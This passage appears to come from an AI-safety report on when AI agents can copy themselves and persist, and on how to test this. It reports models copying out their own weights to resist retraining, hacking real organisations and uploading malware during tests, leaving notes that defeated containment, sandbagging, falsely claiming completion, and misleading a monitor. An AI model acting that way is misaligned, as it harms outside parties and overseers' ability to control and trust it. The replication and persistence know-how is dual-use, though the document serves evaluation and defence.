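The main published case against a separate threshold is in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic thought that Opus 4.6 would probably fail visibly if it tried to escape, and that monitoring would more likely than not detect a failed attempt. An escaped copy might soon run out of money or stop because of a technical error. Even if it kept running, Anthropic considered its potential for catastrophic or irreversible harm low compared with most of the other pathways. The company suggested that the benefit of catching a model trying to escape might outweigh the damage from a successful escape.

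On this view, a copy can do great harm only if it has some other dangerous ability, and thresholds for that ability will detect it. A threshold for copying would also apply to many models that are not very dangerous, and strict safeguards on all of them would waste effort. This is a good argument against using a skill threshold of the kind Anthropic adopted in 2023. Small open-weight models can now install copies of themselves when someone supplies a machine, and that by itself has not caused a disaster.

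The argument is weaker where existing thresholds don't measure what makes agents persist. In Air and colleagues' experiments, successive versions of Claude Opus got better at copying but not at breaking in, so a cyber test based on the break-in would have shown almost no change. Also, not every company has a cyber threshold. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy doesn't include one.

A threshold for general autonomy would probably have detected the improvement, because much of copying is ordinary technical work and the models' time horizons rose over the same period. But Anthropic no longer has its autonomy checkpoint, and its threshold for automated research is far higher. An agent might be able to maintain a population of copies long before it could replace an entire research staff.

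Anthropic's conclusion also applies to one model, under the company's own monitoring, in early 2026. With an open-weight model there is no escape to detect, because people can run it on their own machines from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that a private model's escape could be harmful even if the agent achieved nothing afterwards, since criminals might steal the weights from a less secure server.

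Another reason for a separate threshold is that an agent could become more capable over time. *Signals in the Noise* describes a feedback loop in which an agent with more resources becomes more capable and can then gain more resources. If this is right, tests of the first copy could understate what its successors would do. The loop is still speculative. Clymer and colleagues are highly uncertain whether AI systems will improve themselves rapidly at all, and an agent that cannot pay for its own tokens would struggle to pay for research to improve itself.

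There is a stronger case for basing the threshold on whether defenders can remove an agent's copies than on how well the agent can copy itself. A developer would have to show that defenders would remove copies faster than the agent replaced them, even at a budget a plausible attacker could afford. This threshold would not affect most models, and it would suit the newer policies, which more often rely on a reasoned safety case than on a test score. Early assessments would rest on rough estimates of how many machines are vulnerable and how quickly their owners respond. The developer could correct a mistake about a private model by restricting access, but it would need a convincing case before publishing an open-weight model because it could not recall the weights.

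## How evaluations could measure persistence

Nobody has published a test in which an agent's copies spread while someone removes them. A developer would need such a test to show that defenders would remove copies faster than the agent replaced them. Existing evaluations measure separate skills, or whether agents copy themselves without being told to, and a fuller test could build on both.

### Existing tests of skill

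The most thorough set of skill tests is RepliBench, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Black and colleagues started from an agent that replicates across the internet and worked backwards to the abilities it would need. They sorted these into four domains: obtaining resources, copying model weights out of a protected system, setting up a copy on another machine, and keeping that copy running for long periods. According to AISI, the final version has 86 tasks in 20 families. In one family, an agent has to open a cloud account and pass simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it has to install a copy that can install a further copy.

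Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five models in the final RepliBench paper. It scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, but on only nine when tested on the hardest version of each. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds on 7% of independent attempts would score above 50%. RepliBench is therefore a reasonable guide to what an operator who keeps retrying could achieve, but a high score doesn't show that a model is reliable.

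The scores have risen since. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers 11 of the 20 families. On these, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at setting up copies and keeping them running, the tasks that matter most for continued existence. These results are more than a year old, and Air and colleagues' experiments suggest that agents have since become much better at copying.

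A smaller benchmark treats replication and persistence as two separate scales. Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025), in *SOCK*, defined six levels of each.

| Level | Replication | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copies a file within its own folder | Ends when the program that started it ends |
| 1 | Starts a new program on the same machine | Keeps running in the background |
| 2 | Copies itself to a neighbouring virtual machine | Restarts on a schedule |
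| 3 | Copies itself to a remote machine | Restarts automatically as part of the system |
| 4 | Spreads across a network | Hides in the core of the operating system |
| 5 | Manages copies on many systems | Survives beneath the operating system |

Eight models each tried five tasks, and they passed 26 of the 40 attempts. The highest level any model reached on each scale was 2, which was also the highest level the tasks tested, so the result does not show the limits of the models' abilities. The tasks were also easier than full replication because the agent had to copy its code but not a set of weights, and the test stopped after one copy.

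Raizada and colleagues combine the results into an "R-score", which is unrelated to the reproduction number R. Agents score higher for succeeding, and also for being fast, using few resources and going unnoticed. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five tasks but scored only 7.58, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two and scored 52.76. That ranking is a poor guide to persistence, because a slow agent that always succeeds eventually may be harder to remove than a quick one that usually fails.

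### Why the parts don't add up to the whole

Black and colleagues designed RepliBench mainly to show when an agent can't replicate. If an agent fails at a task that replication requires, it probably can't replicate. But AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate, or that it would try.

Scores in the four domains don't measure whether an agent can retry a failed step in practice, and retries can greatly change its chance of completing all four. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time in each domain, and the results are independent. It would complete all four 13% of the time with one attempt at each, and 77% of the time with up to three attempts at each.

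Agents also fail between steps, and tests of separate skills miss these failures. In Air and colleagues' trials, Qwen3.5-122B took full control of the first target in 30 runs but started the second agent, which was meant to do the copying, in only 15 of them. Against the third set of targets, it took control in 90 runs and started the second agent in 29. Most of these attempts failed at the handover to the second agent, even though the model was able to both break in and copy.

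Evaluations should test the whole process and record how far each run gets. Air and colleagues tracked eight milestones, from finding the target's website to getting a reply from the new copy. Claude Opus 4.5 left a working copy in only 16% of the runs it did not refuse, but in 70% of those runs it launched the model on the target, which left only the last step. The next version, released three months later, left a working copy in 81%. Testers who looked only at the 16% would have had much less warning of this increase.

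### Whether agents copy themselves unprompted

In all of these tests, the agent is told what to do, so they measure ability. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure propensity instead, without telling the agents to replicate. They tested 18 models, three of them both with and without a reasoning step, for a total of 21 configurations. Each agent ran as a service on Kubernetes, software that companies use to run many copies of a program and share work among them.

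In one setting, requests arrived faster than a single copy could handle. The agent was instructed to keep its load at a healthy level and take "appropriate measures" if it rose too high. Adding copies took one command, and three copies were enough. In the other setting, an automatic process was gradually shutting down the agent's copies to save resources, and the agent's "primary mission" was to keep its service available. The researchers ran ten trials of each setting and counted how often an agent overused copying, meaning it made more copies than the task needed.

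| Model | Overuse under heavy load | Overuse during the shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (72 billion parameters) | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |

Zhang and colleagues report that more than half of the agents showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication. That is a generous reading of their results, because although 14 of the 21 configurations overused at least once under heavy load, only seven did so in at least half of their trials. During the shutdowns, 11 overused at least once and eight did so at least half the time. The more useful finding is that the models' behaviour depended heavily on the situation. Claude Sonnet 4 looked like the safest model in one setting and the least safe in the other, while Qwen 2.5 showed the reverse pattern, so no single number could describe either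 model's propensity to copy itself.

It is also doubtful whether this behaviour should count as replication. Online shops add copies of their software every December, and an engineer who runs five copies when three are enough is being cautious or wasteful. In the tests with commercial models, each new copy duplicated only the agent's software, which connected to the same model over the internet. In the shutdown setting, the researchers counted the task as complete only if the agent set up a separate service that would escape the shutdowns. An agent that did this was following its instructions to stay available, so the result is weak evidence of any drive to survive.

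The researchers defend their design by pointing out that many individual developers give agents direct control of their systems, without the approvals a large company would require. They cite an agent that added copies without limit on a user's own cluster. They also compare their scenarios to crash tests, which are simplified but still useful. This is a good defence if the worry is an expensive accident, but it gives less support to the claim that agents replicate to protect themselves.

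Two changes would make such a test more informative. The first is to add a comparison in which the agent looks after an unrelated program, such as a database. If it makes as many unnecessary copies of the database, the behaviour is not specific to self-replication. The second is to set a clear limit that the agent can respect and still finish the job, such as a maximum of three copies. Zhang and colleagues tried something close to this by forbidding agents to use any of the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating, and o4-mini went from replicating in nine of ten trials to two of ten. Claude Sonnet 4 still replicated in all ten, although the researchers write that the Claude models complied perfectly. But the agents could hardly restore the service without using resources, so the instructions contradicted each other.

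When the researchers added a threat to shut the agent down if it failed, o4-mini replicated in three of ten trials instead of two. They call this a concerning tendency, but a difference of one trial could easily be chance.

The rate at which a model tries to persist means little without a description of the situation that produced it. In an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, which Air and colleagues cite, Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials after training on documents that said it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The rate in the comparison group was 0.5%. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at replication in its own tests by the end of 2025.

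### A fuller design

A test of persistence should keep the model and the harness fixed and vary what an operator can buy, such as longer runs or more copies. Suppose testers have 100 million tokens for each trial. They could use all the tokens in one long run, divide them among ten separate runs, or divide them among ten copies that can message each other. Comparing the long run with the separate runs would show whether the agent gains more from continuing or from starting afresh, and comparing the separate runs with the communicating copies would show what working together adds. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run did not include such a comparison.

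Repeating the trials at 10 million and one billion tokens would show how the results change with the token budget. The trials also need a separate time limit, because some things, such as moving 100 gigabytes of weights or waiting for a defender to lose interest, take hours regardless of how many tokens an agent has.

The test also needs a defender, which at its simplest would be a program that removes copies at a chosen rate. Testers could start ten copies on a closed network, set the program to remove each copy after an average of 12 hours, and record for 30 days whether any copy was still working. They would then repeat the test with averages of two days and a week. The main result would be a set of curves showing the share of populations that survive to each day. These would show roughly how quickly defenders would have to remove copies to make a population die out.

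A program that removes copies at random makes some agents look more persistent than they are. It is no more likely to remove a copy that sends thousands of requests than one that sends few, and it does not exploit the fact that all the copies use the same password. A later round should therefore use skilled people, with their own AI tools, who can repair flaws and close accounts as well as delete copies. It should also define survival strictly. Air and colleagues counted a copy as working if its model answered a request, but a test of persistence should also require the copy to resume the original task.

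Testers should also vary what each copy inherits. In Zhou and Freeman's experiments, later copies were better at setting up a model when they had notes from earlier copies. To find out why, a test could compare copies given those notes with copies given no notes and copies given equally long notes about an unrelated job. It could then move copies with the real notes to unfamiliar machines. If the notes help only on machines like those the earlier copies saw, a changing network would remove much of the benefit.

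Cost limits how many of these tests anyone can run. Air and colleagues estimate that renting one data-centre processor that can run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1–2 an hour. A one-hour run with an attacking machine and a target would therefore cost $2–4, and 50 runs would cost at most $200. A survival test on a population of ten machines for 30 days would cost $7,200–14,400, and testing 20 such populations at each of three removal rates would cost roughly $430,000–860,000. An AI company could easily afford this, but most university groups could not. Testers could save money by testing the fastest and slowest removal rates first and adding the middle one only if the results differ.

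### Estimating R from trials

Until someone runs survival tests, the results of ordinary replication trials allow a rough estimate of R, the average number of working copies that one copy makes before it is removed. If a copy can try T targets in that time, and each attempt leaves a working copy with probability p, then

R = T × p

R is above 1 when T is greater than 1/p. At Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of 33%, a copy would have to try more than three targets before someone removed it. The table gives the same calculation for other results from Air and colleagues' trials.

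| Result | Runs that left a working copy | Targets a copy must try for R to exceed 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, without refusals | 16 of 48 (33%) | More than 3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, with refusals | 16 of 59 (27%) | More than 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, third hop, without refusals | 6 of 94 (6%) | More than 15 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, third hop, with refusals | 6 of 421 (1.4%) | More than 70 |

The rows with refusals apply to copies of the published model, and the rows without them apply to copies whose refusals an attacker has trained away. The two results are similar for Qwen3.6-27B but differ more than fourfold for Qwen3.5-122B, because it refused 78% of the time at the third hop. An evaluation should report both results.

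Chance adds further uncertainty. Sixteen successes in 48 runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 22% to 47%, so the number of targets needed could range from 2.1 to 4.6.

An agent that fails every test run may still be able to spread. If it fails 50 times out of 50, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 6%. At that rate, a copy that could try 20 targets would have an R of about 1.2, and its population could grow. To rule out an R above 1 with the same confidence, testers would need 59 failures in a row if a copy could try 20 targets, and 299 if it could try 100. In general, they need about three failed runs for every target a copy could try.

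These estimates apply only to targets as easy as those in the test, so T should count only machines that are both vulnerable and able to run the model. Suppose one machine in 10,000 qualifies and the agent succeeds on a third of those. For R to exceed 1, a copy would have to examine more than 30,000 machines before it is removed, which would take more than 12.5 days at 100 machines an hour. The share of suitable machines is a guess, and only a survey of real computers could supply the real figure.

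The formula also assumes that each copy is the same as its parent, but Claude Opus 4.6 installed Qwen3.5-122B instead of another Opus. Suppose that Opus, with its 81% success rate, tries ten targets and leaves about eight Qwen copies, and that each of those can try four targets with a 19% chance of success. The Qwen copies have an R of 0.76, so the population dies out after about 34 copies in all. If each could try six targets, R would be 1.14 and the population could grow without further help from Opus. In both cases, Opus affects only the starting number of copies, and whether they last depends on Qwen. Opus has no R of its own here because it never produces another Opus. An agent made mostly of text files would have its own R if all its copies used the same commercial model, but only for as long as the company let them.

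### What can distort the results

A weak harness makes a model look less capable than it is. AISI found that in late 2024 the best available harness raised average success on a software-repair benchmark by almost 40% over a minimal one, although the gap has since narrowed. Testers should try more than one harness and report how much work went into each, because an attacker with a few months will look for a better harness than the first one that works.

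Agents that recognise a test can distort the result in either direction. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that some models in RepliBench noticed that their surroundings were simulated and refused to continue. Others claimed to have finished when they had done nothing, or skipped parts of the task that seemed unethical. A model might also deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its tests and found no model reasoning about sandbagging, though in a few cases models noticed the test and acted differently. AISI adds that its methods could miss a model that did not write down its intentions.

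A test can also overstate risk if a model behaves worse because it thinks nothing is real. In September 2026, Anthropic described a simulated hacking exercise that had no permitted solution. Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs. In every harmful run, the model had correctly stated that some part of the situation was fake, so Anthropic is cautious about what these rates imply for real systems. Testers can at most vary how realistic the surroundings look and report whether the behaviour changes.

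Extrapolating to larger token budgets is also risky. If an agent's success rate rises steadily up to 100 million tokens, it may keep rising at one billion or level off because only impossible tasks remain. Testers can check their extrapolation method by using the results at one million and ten million tokens to predict the result at 100 million. If that prediction fails, they have no reason to trust the method's prediction for one billion.

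### When the test itself does harm

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments, which were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic, although Claude had been told in its prompts that there was no connection.

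In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It recognised each time that the company was real but never stopped because of it. An internal research model could not reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real, but when Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the same run, it usually continued the attack.

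Claude Mythos 5's upload of the malicious package to PyPI is a good example of continued effort. To register, it needed an email address, which required a phone number, which required money. It tried several ways to get the money, and all of them failed. It then went back and found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it.

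In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded instead that the models had acted recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real. It had also found a fourth incident, from January, in records that the first search missed. A scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

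The models did not escape or copy themselves. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on whether they escaped. Each run in the four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and the agent stopped when the run ended. The same set-up mistake would be more dangerous in a test of persistence, because the agents would have instructions to spread and to replace any copy that someone removed. Some might still be running after the testers had switched everything off.

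AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access in the test where one of them tried to get malicious code into a public software project. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. This undermined containment, and it also spoiled the measurement because the testers had meant the runs to be separate attempts, but in some runs agents used another agent's work.

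Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the precautions the company now asks of anyone who tests its unreleased models without their usual safeguards against cyberattacks. Tests should run in a sealed environment with no internet access except a connection to the model, and testers should check that the environment is sealed before every evaluation. They should first ask the model to try to break out, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. They should also confirm that the task can be solved, since agents given impossible tasks tend to look for solutions elsewhere. Prompts should tell the agent not to use the internet, rather than claim that it has no access. A monitor should watch each run and end it if the agent goes beyond what the test allows.

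Evaluators also need to choose carefully what the monitor sees. When Anthropic gave the record of the PyPI incident to one of its existing monitors, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. But with the internal research model, the monitor probably raised an alarm only because the model had written that it had caused harm. It would be safest to run one monitor that reads the reasoning and another that sees only the actions.

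Tests with copies need further limits that the agent can't change. Testers can use a fixed set of machines on a physically separate network, cut the power at a set time, and erase every disk afterwards. That separation would stop agents from downloading weights from Hugging Face, so testers could give them a local copy of the site.

Publishing a harness tuned to test how well an agent can spread also carries a risk, because it would be just as useful to someone who wanted the agent to spread. Air and colleagues released their prompts and set-up code, which lets others check the work, but they had not tuned their harness and their targets were artificial. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks. AISI's approach is better for a tuned harness, since most readers would need only the survival curves and the estimate of R.
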